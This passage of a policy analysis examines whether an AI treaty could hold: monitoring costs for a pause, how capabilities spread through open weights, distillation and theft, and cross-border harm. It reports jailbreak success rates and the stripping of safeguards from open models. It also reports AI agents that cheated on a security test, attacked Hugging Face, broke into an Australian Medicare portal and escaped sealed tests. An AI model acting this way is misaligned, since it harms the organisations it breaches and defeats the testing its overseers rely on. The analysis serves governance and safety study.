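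Whether it would want to cheat depends on the chance of getting caught. Gan gives each country a score of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for a breakout that the other side does not answer in time. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in the race. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would find a breakout, in findings per month, and w the response window in months. The chance that they find it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and cheating does not pay as long as

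3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to mw ≥ 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds over a race.

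| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of deterrence, as a share of the gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 67% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 120% |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the agreement is no longer supportable. A fixed detection deadline for inspectors would fail in a similar way. Suppose inspectors had promised to find any breakout within a year, which is fast enough at the start of the pause. If the follower cheated in month 12 and the inspectors found out ten months later, they would have kept their promise, but the follower would already have been ahead for more than a month.

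An agreement can be "supportable" without being safe. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. Even if both countries paid as much as the agreement is worth to them, inspectors would catch just under half. These odds are enough to deter cheating in the model because a government that cheats has a lot to lose. A government that thought a successful breakout would be catastrophic might want much better odds before it signed.

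### How much depends on the inputs

The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. His variants show which inputs matter most.

| Change to the model | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|---|
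| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Responding takes one month after detection | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Responding takes two months after detection | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement lasts until a follower that cheated could no longer catch up before the end of the planned 36-month pause. The rows on slower responses may be the most realistic, because governments would probably argue about what the evidence meant, whereas the model assumes that a finding is true and public. Each month of argument would shorten the agreement by about four months.

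Gan's figures for the risk of catastrophe matter even more. The main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. Gan's simulation of a two-country race, which he fitted to the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75% for development at full speed, gives 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather stay paused than join the race, so the rival would not believe its threat to restart. The agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the risk in a race were 28%, cooperation would be worth so little that the agreement would last only a few days.

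The model also treats any overtaking as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that outperforms the best human experts. If being first to that level is all that matters, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. The 18.9-month figure therefore applies only if a country could use a temporary lead to do something irreversible, such as disabling its rival's data centres.

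### What a five-year pause would need

Plan A includes a five-year pause, but in Gan's main example the agreement is supportable for less than a third of that time. Planning a longer pause does not help. When he assumed slower AI progress and doubled the planned pause from three years to six, the last supportable date was still month 19.1.

Cheaper monitoring would not be enough by itself either. In Gan's equations for a five-year pause, halving the monitoring cost would allow the agreement to be sustained until about month 37. Finding the chips would help about as much. In his model, the follower can put its whole normal research programme into a breakout, but if inspectors had located nine-tenths of its chips, it could use only the remaining tenth. Its own research would then run at about a third of the speed, and the agreement would last until about month 39. With both improvements, it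 would last almost the full five years. This assumes that the follower still learns from the leader's work as quickly as before, and that inspectors keep finding nine-tenths of the chips as the stock grows.

The other solution is to stop the growth in compute, since that growth shortens the window. Without it, the same equations give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months. Plan A would allow compute to grow, while the MIRI draft and Wenger's limit on new gigawatts would restrain it. For a pause of several years, Gan's model supports a limit on new chips, even though such a limit would also hold back ordinary uses of AI. The limit would not help against new algorithms, and Baker and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to eventually make any fixed limit unenforceable. They see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

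### Two rivals of nearly equal strength

Every version of Gan's model has only two countries, yet the agreement can last for most of the pause or fail on the first day. The small-numbers argument therefore leaves out how the two countries compare.

A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would accept, so the agreement could never start. If the two countries were also equal in capability, one that broke out would take the lead immediately. An agreement could then work only if a short lead were not decisive. It would be supportable until month 12.4 if winning took a 12-month lead, but would never be supportable if six months were enough.

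The United States and China are somewhere between these cases. The measured lag of six to seven months is close to Gan's assumption, but he assumes the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. The leading Chinese developers have about 6%, or a sixteenth, of the compute of the American ones. By Gan's square-root rule, their own research would run at a quarter of the American speed. In his variant closest to this case, the follower catches up in 9.1 months and the agreement lasts until month 8, less than half as long as in the main example.

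Terms that would make a deal fairer to China would also give the United States less time to respond if China cheated. If both countries could add the same amount of compute, as China would prefer, the American advantage in the earlier example would shrink to 4 to 1. Chinese research would then run at half the American speed, and an agreement could barely begin at Gan's monitoring cost. Halving that cost would let even two countries with equal compute start an agreement, but the agreement would last only about five months if one country was six months behind.

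## Does having few developers keep the capability in few hands?

Having few developers limits where a capability first appears, but it seldom keeps others from getting that capability for much longer than a year. Outsiders can use a frontier model on the developer's servers as soon as it goes on sale. They can also get the same or similar abilities by downloading an open-weight rival, training a model on the original's outputs, or stealing its weights. Otherwise, they can wait until better methods make an equivalent training run affordable.

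| Route | What an outsider gets | Delay after the first developer | Who can still prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the developer's model | Answers and actions, but not the weights | None once the model is on sale | The developer |
| Downloading an open-weight model | Full control of a somewhat weaker model | Roughly half a year | Nobody, after release |
| Distillation | Part of a stronger model's ability | Months | The stronger model's developer, in part |
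| Theft | The model itself | Possibly none | The developer, until a copy gets out |
| Training an equivalent | A model of one's own | One year to many, depending on the budget | Whoever controls the chips |

### Using a model on the developer's servers

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Other people use frontier models through other companies' software, which sends requests to the developer's servers. If having a capability means being able to use it, more than a billion people already have most of what the frontier developers sell.

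The developer still controls the computers that hold the model's weights, so it can refuse requests, limit how many each customer sends, watch for abuse and close accounts. A government can also make the developer withdraw a model from everyone, as the American export control order made Anthropic do for 19 days in the summer of 2026. A treaty could build on these powers, for instance by requiring developers to check the identity of anyone who wants help finding security flaws.

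Developers can also restrict who gets a new model first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their own software. Z.ai copied the idea in August, at first letting only chosen security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Access controls do much less about what a user has already obtained. Someone who gets working attack code from a model keeps it after the company closes the account. Controls also depend on recognising harmful requests, and users look for wordings that get past the safeguards (jailbreaking). Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which American models complied with 8% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 94% for DeepSeek's R1-0528. If each rewording had an independent 8% chance of working,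 an attacker who tried ten would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, though a developer that monitored its users might close the account first.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight release lets others run a model without relying on its developer. Axios reported that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so customers would have to rely on Moonshot's servers for only 11 days. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that Moonshot did publish them. At 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was the largest open-weight model so far, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5*, although Moonshot itself ranked it below the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

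Z.ai's restrictions on GLM-5.3 did not last long either. By mid-October, Epoch AI was listing it as the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities. CAISI judged its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes British government tests in which GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February on narrow tasks, but only one from the previous November on longer attacks.

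On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen write that an American frontier developer tested Z.ai's newest open-weight model, GLM-5.3, in September. According to them, it could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since Epoch AI's broader cyber index puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, but building exploits is one of the skills that governments most want to contain.

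Safeguards do little to limit an open-weight model, because users can remove them. The chairmen estimate that this takes a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Attackers are already using open-weight models. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

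Most users of Chinese open-weight models have ordinary reasons for choosing them. The committees spent seven months examining three American companies that use these models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families, and Anysphere built its Cursor coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Price is a large part of the attraction, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text.

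Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers probably care more about price than most AI customers do, so the share for the whole market would be lower. On the other hand, the data omits companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

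The adoption figures matter for a treaty because they show how hard a recall would be, even though using a cheap model to answer customers' questions does not give Airbnb a dangerous capability. The chairmen compare Chinese models with the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which a congressional committee warned about in 2012 and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. Inspectors could find a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from. If Washington and Beijing later agreed that a published model was too dangerous, they would have no list of the copies.

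The chairmen's proposals would not keep the capability in few hands. They want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, but they also recommend a national initiative to build American open-weight models. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the initiative's developers would get "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, which sounds like authorised distillation. Uren considers an American alternative essential. Such a model might well reduce dependence on China, but it would also give anybody another near-frontier model to download.

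China may be moving the other way. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. The rules therefore could not restrict Kimi K3, which is already public, but they might give Beijing a say over its successors, since open-source exports would still need a simplified licence. In May, Anthropic observed that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. If both trends continue, a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models may be easier to negotiate than it looked a year ago, because the Chinese government would be giving up less.

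### Distillation and theft

Distillation lets a company train a model on the answers of another model whose weights it never sees. If those answers include worked solutions to hard problems, the student model can learn some of the method too. Distillation can also take far less compute than training the original model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used 3% of the original training compute. However, DistilBERT's developers had full access to the teacher, while someone using a customer account usually sees only text.

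In May 2026, Anthropic attributed the small gap between American and Chinese models mainly to two workarounds. One is access to American chips, through smuggling or rented data centres abroad. Anthropic cited a federal case in which prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI found a discrepancy in trade records that fits smuggling on this scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

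The other workaround is distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. The White House's science office gave a similar warning in April, describing "industrial-scale" campaigns run mainly from China, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Anthropic sells the models in question and wants tighter rules against its competitors, so its claims need outside support. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that Chinese developers depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said companies use it to avoid building their own data pipelines.

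The Chinese replies described earlier, from Fudan University and Global Times, mostly attack Anthropic's motives. Moonshot's disclosures about Kimi K3 address the charge about chips more directly. Tom's Hardware reports that they point to Nvidia chips made for export and to a second, unnamed supplier. If so, K3 did not need banned hardware. As for distillation, The Decoder notes that American supporters of open-weight models increasingly defend it as an ordinary technique.

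Distillation probably has limits. A student model learns best what its teacher's answers cover, and The Decoder suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 does well on popular benchmarks but lags in hacking and mathematics. This is weak evidence, because Moonshot may have cared less about those skills. Blocking fraudulent accounts would leave lawful channels open. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen are also worried about American data-labelling companies that sell training data to Chinese developers.

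Theft would give an outsider the whole model with no loss of quality. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transfer that in a little over two hours. Training also produces many copies, because developers spread the weights across many chips and save them at intervals. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

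Nobody can say how common theft is, since successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet. Theft creates a problem for a treaty because nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett points out that if the United States and China agreed to delete a dangerous model, each could do so honestly and still be unable to convince the other. He concludes that governments should stop such a model before it is trained, because once it is trained they would have to monitor every group of chips able to run it.

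### Training the same thing with less compute

Even if the developers kept their models perfectly secure, others could catch up, because better algorithms and training data steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is California's threshold, and the requirement falls threefold a year. After *t* years it is 10²⁶/3ᵗ. After three years that is 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's higher threshold. At the rate used earlier, the original run would need about 8,000 chips for a year and the later one about 300. A treaty that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ would no longer stop anyone from building the system it was meant to restrict.

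Threefold is a cautious assumption. It comes from an older study of models from 2012 to 2023, which covered only pre-training. The newer estimates are higher, and they differ enormously:

- Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* implies a sixfold fall each year.
- Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who wrote *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026, guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.
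- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, late October 2026) found that sources still disagree by a factor of ten. To show why this matters, the next table takes a result that first required 10²⁶ FLOP and gives the time needed to reproduce it three years later on 16 H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft treaty would allow outside monitored data centres.

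| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 18 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | 6 months |
| 20-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | 23 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 20 hours |

Small groups of chips stay harmless for a long time under the slowest estimate, but with a tenfold fall, a group of chips that the treaty's inspectors would never visit could repeat the work in half a year.

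The bottom rows are probably too pessimistic. MIRI's method takes each level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measures how fast that minimum falls. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which used so much compute for what they could do that almost any later model looks efficient beside them. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help negotiators much. If the first developer to reach a capability uses far more compute than necessary, a threshold based on that run will become less effective quickly in the first year and more slowly afterwards.

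Another reason for doubt is that some improvements work best in very large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind, the adoption of the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. In one comparison that Ho reproduces, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Somebody with 16 chips would therefore miss part of the gain that a frontier developer gets. But the largest experiments in the study used only 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of California's threshold, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues at that scale.

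Ho also suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better data, some of which stronger models generate. If so, followers catch up partly by training on the output of stronger models, though existing models would still help them reach today's frontier if the leading developers stopped.

Automated research could make thresholds fail sooner. Tadepalli models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which AI systems can do. In 49% of his simulations, progress keeps accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. The result depends mostly on the rate of efficiency gains, which nobody can measure well. Acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, but it occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, which could slow progress. Even so, a treaty that froze the number of chips but let companies keep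 automating research might not freeze capabilities.

### Running a model is getting cheaper too

People sometimes confuse these figures with another estimate from Epoch AI, which found in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall of five to ten times a year.

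These are the costs of running an already trained model. They reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better software. Using 13 in the training formula would give 4.6 × 10²² FLOP after three years instead of 3.7 × 10²⁴, about 80 times too low if the threefold rate is right. Lower running costs help whoever already has access to a frontier model, but they don't help anyone train one. A fraudster who can afford a thousand conversations with victims this year could afford 13,000 next year.

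### What still slows the spread

Frontier companies hold back their strongest models for months, which should make distillation harder because outsiders cannot download or query a model kept inside the company. But Mythos Preview suggests that secrecy has a limited effect. Anthropic never put it on general sale, yet Z.ai's open-weight model matched its ability to build exploits about five months later. Z.ai may have learned from other American models that were on sale by then, so a treaty that delayed only one company's release might have achieved little.

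The number of chips a new owner has limits what they can do with a model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one terabyte of weights needs 13 of them. That is within the MIRI draft's limit of 16, and a tiny fraction of what training takes. A thief with 13 chips could run one copy, while a company with the 300,000 H100-equivalents in SpaceX's Colossus 1 could run about 23,000. Only companies and states that own large data centres could do tasks that need a huge number of copies, such as automating a whole field of research. But a thief could do a task that needs one good answer nearly as well as they could.

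China's own supply of chips is small enough for this to matter. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. Anthropic cites an analysis that put Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. But each chip will do more work as the methods for running models improve. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold.

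Governments could also lower a compute threshold as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to drop to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three. If the true rate were tenfold, that schedule would leave the limit 37 times too high by the third year. An annual review that tests what the best small models can do would be safer than a fixed schedule. Every reduction would bring more organisations under the rules, and many companies and universities could obtain 300 chips. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He therefore expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to also need limits on research, as in the MIRI draft.

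Even a short delay is valuable. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. They did this before attackers could download a comparable model. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. That is mildly reassuring, but the second poll came soon after the release of GLM-5.3, and a survey of individuals would miss most attacks on banks or government agencies.

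A treaty could lengthen the delay before a capability spreads, even if it didn't close every route by which it spreads. An agreement that postponed a capability by 18 months would also postpone any copies, because nobody can download, distil or steal a model that does not exist. Other developers could use those months to catch up through their own research. The treaty would help more if it also covered trained models, with minimum standards for protecting weights and a waiting period before anyone publishes them.

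### Preparing for wide access

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, society cannot rely mainly on well-behaved models or on keeping the technology in few hands. They call *resilience*, the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central.

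Their argument depends on organisations changing slowly. A new capability affects the world only after people have adopted it, and laws, habits and professional rules slow adoption. They criticise the AI industry's strongest opponents for sharing the industry's belief that capability decides everything, and for concentrating on slowing its development. They accept that a slower pace can provide valuable time. So their disagreement with supporters of a treaty is partly about priorities, since a government could fund better defences and negotiate limits at the same time.

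Companies can already gain some resilience through routine precautions. DoorDash told the congressional committees that it treats everything a Chinese model produces as untrusted, checks that nobody has altered the model files, and uses several overlapping safeguards. These precautions work whether the danger comes from the Chinese government, a criminal or a mistake, and they do not depend on another government keeping a promise.

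Kapoor and colleagues also expect less from automated research than Tadepalli's model implies. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues see AI improving fast at tasks where a computer can check the answer, with a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. This gap offers less reassurance about compute thresholds than about research in general, because making training more efficient is largely a checkable task. A developer can measure whether a change reached the same score with less compute.

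Barnett would reply that resilience comes too late for the worst cases. If somebody published a model able to cause a catastrophe, he argues, governments could find it almost impossible to stop people running it. The two positions differ most on whether defenders can prepare between a capability's first appearance and its general availability. Firefox's developers could, because they can send a fix to every user within days. A water company that replaces its control systems every 15 years could do little with six months' warning, and would gain far more from an agreement that held the capability back for several years.

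## Can a few capable actors still do worldwide harm?

Having few developers limits how many organisations can make a dangerous mistake, but a single mistake can affect any country with an internet connection. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered an Australian government portal and another company's systems. The damage was small, but rules about releasing models would not have prevented either incident. A treaty would need to change how developers behave as well as limit how many there are. Their behaviour is easier to change when there are few of them, although the first companies to let inspectors in have kept a lot of control over what the inspectors see.

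### Number and conduct

Suppose every developer has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year, and that what happens at one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one of *n* developers causes a disaster is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p*.

| Developers | Yearly chance of disaster for each | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
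|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 64% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |

Going from 50 developers to five greatly reduces the chance of disaster if each developer behaves as before. But if the five race each other and cut corners until each has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the overall risk is slightly higher than with 50 careful developers at 1% each. Risk also accumulates over time. Five developers at 2% a year have the same 64% chance of at least one disaster over ten years as 50 developers at 2% have in one year.

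Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. If he is right, a treaty that kept newcomers out but let its members keep racing could lead to the situation described in the third row of the table.

AI developers hire each other's staff and use similar methods, so a weakness in one company's models may exist in all of them. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* said that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem of models acting against their developers' intentions. OpenAI was answering a lawsuit at the time, but Amodei, of its competitor Anthropic, had already written that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company.

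Suppose each developer's 2% annual risk consists of a 1% chance that a shared flaw causes a disaster at every company and a 1% chance of a disaster of its own. The chance of at least one disaster among five developers then falls from 10% to 6%, but the chance that all five fail in the same year rises from about one in 300 million to about 1%. Shared methods therefore make disasters less frequent but much more widespread. A shared flaw might also disable the defence, since Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools against carelessly built AI.

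An organisation that downloads or steals a model gets the model's flaws without the developer's precautions. Through copying, 50 organisations may be running models from only five developers. Those using the same model face linked risks because they share its flaws, but each decides how carefully to use it.

### Harm before release

Developers test their most capable models on long tasks with tools, sometimes including internet access. These models often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and a large company runs too many tests for its staff to read all the records. A model that breaks out of a test or violates a restriction can affect outside systems months before it goes on sale.

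The most serious known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California later filed a complaint alleging that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to a research model it used only internally.

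Testing the finished model could not have caught this. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, makes this point and adds that the risk often depends on the company as much as on the model. For example, if a developer's monitors miss some of its internal agents, examining the model alone will not reveal the problem. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

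OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity on the internet. By late September it had notified dozens of outside organisations of possible harm, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Some of the websites involved were government or university sites, partly because research tasks send models to authoritative sources. An agent looking for a country's health statistics will naturally go to the website of that country's health department, so a test run in the United States can easily cause a security incident for a foreign government.

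Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs an Australian incident from documents tabled in the country's parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

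Australian officials called the effects relatively minor. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and what it did see included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. These incidents are good evidence that a developer's systems can reach across borders by accident, but much weaker evidence that the harm could be worldwide. To support the claim of worldwide harm, Amodei relies on a September forecast that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults might take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He knows these systems well and runs a competitor of OpenAI, and outsiders have little basis for judging his dates.

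### Which state would have answered?

A treaty that only capped the size of training runs would not have covered the Australian breach, because the agent did the damage while OpenAI was using the model. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September would not have helped either, because Australia is not part of it.

If a treaty worded like the Outer Space Treaty had instead forbidden developers' systems from entering foreign computers without permission, the United States would have been responsible to Australia for the breach itself. Under wording like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, it would have been responsible only for failing to ban such conduct or enforce the ban. If OpenAI had run the agent on rented chips in a third country, that country might have shared responsibility for supervising the test.

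The Hugging Face attack would have been mostly an American matter, because both companies are American. MeriTalk, citing newspaper reports, lists the departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the organisations affected by OpenAI's models. Those incidents would also have been mostly American matters. A treaty would add little to American law in these cases. Anthropic has disclosed that its Claude models got out of supposedly sealed tests and into outside organisations' real systems. Under a treaty, the United States would have answered to whichever countries those organisations were in.

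Australia mostly complained about how long OpenAI took to give notice after discovering the hack. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to checking the facts, and that an Australian taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime.

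A duty to warn would be easier to negotiate than rules on compensation. The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation, and governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months of the accident. By contrast, OpenAI reports incidents under a voluntary policy from September 2026, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A treaty could set a deadline for warnings that runs from the day a developer discovers an intrusion, and each government could name an office that answers at any hour. Australia's own nine-day delay suggests that such an office matters as well as the deadline.

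### Outsiders and exempt programmes

One capable developer outside a treaty could cancel much of what the treaty achieved. If nine developers, about the number now at or near the frontier, each had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be 17%. If a treaty halved the risk for eight of them while the ninth raced ahead and its risk rose to 10%, the combined chance would still be 17%. If the ninth had also joined and halved its risk, the combined chance would have been 9%. Like the earlier figures, these are illustrative, and they also assume that the developers' risks are independent.

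The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 did not stop countries that stayed outside it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, but France kept testing there until 1974 and China until 1980. Australia, worried about fallout from the French tests in the Pacific, took France to the International Court of Justice. The treaty was still worth having, because its three original parties had carried out nearly all the earlier atmospheric tests.

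American and Chinese officials each tend to see the other country as the outsider. On 8 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing probably fears an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model more than it fears its own developers. The US government has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, but it exempted Chinese open-weight models from its unpublished framework for frontier AI after American technology companies objected to action against those models. An American customer can therefore get a Chinese model that has had fewer official checks than its American rivals.

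Military and intelligence programmes would be harder to include in a treaty than a reluctant company. Governments prefer to keep them out of agreements, as the national-security terms of the Council of Europe's convention show. A secret programme could use the same kinds of model as a commercial one, but with fewer outsiders to notice a fault. Intelligence agencies break into foreign computers, so if one of their AI agents did so by accident, the victim would probably take it for a deliberate attack, and the agency would have good reasons not to explain.

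Under the nuclear accident convention, reporting accidents that involve nuclear weapons is voluntary. A similar clause for military AI would be weak but better than none, because a government could use it to say that an intrusion was unintended before the other side retaliated. A voluntary clause would be nearly useless for limits on training, because governments could move the forbidden work into exempt military programmes.

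### Would a treaty protect the companies it names?

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support soon after Amodei proposed slowing down. Alberto points out that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate progress at the frontier, so they could slow down without losing their lead. Global Times attacked the plan, complaining of "regulatory monopolies" among other things. The companies may sincerely fear the technology and still benefit from rules that make it harder to compete with them.

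Safety rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends it. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide, and few newcomers could match that. Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and the same non-profit, METR, is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a treaty required every frontier developer to have a team of skilled evaluators before training a model, a newcomer with enough chips might still be unable to start.

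A treaty that names its privileged members can also lead the countries it most needs to stay out. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India objected to this division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, never joined, and tested its first device in 1974.

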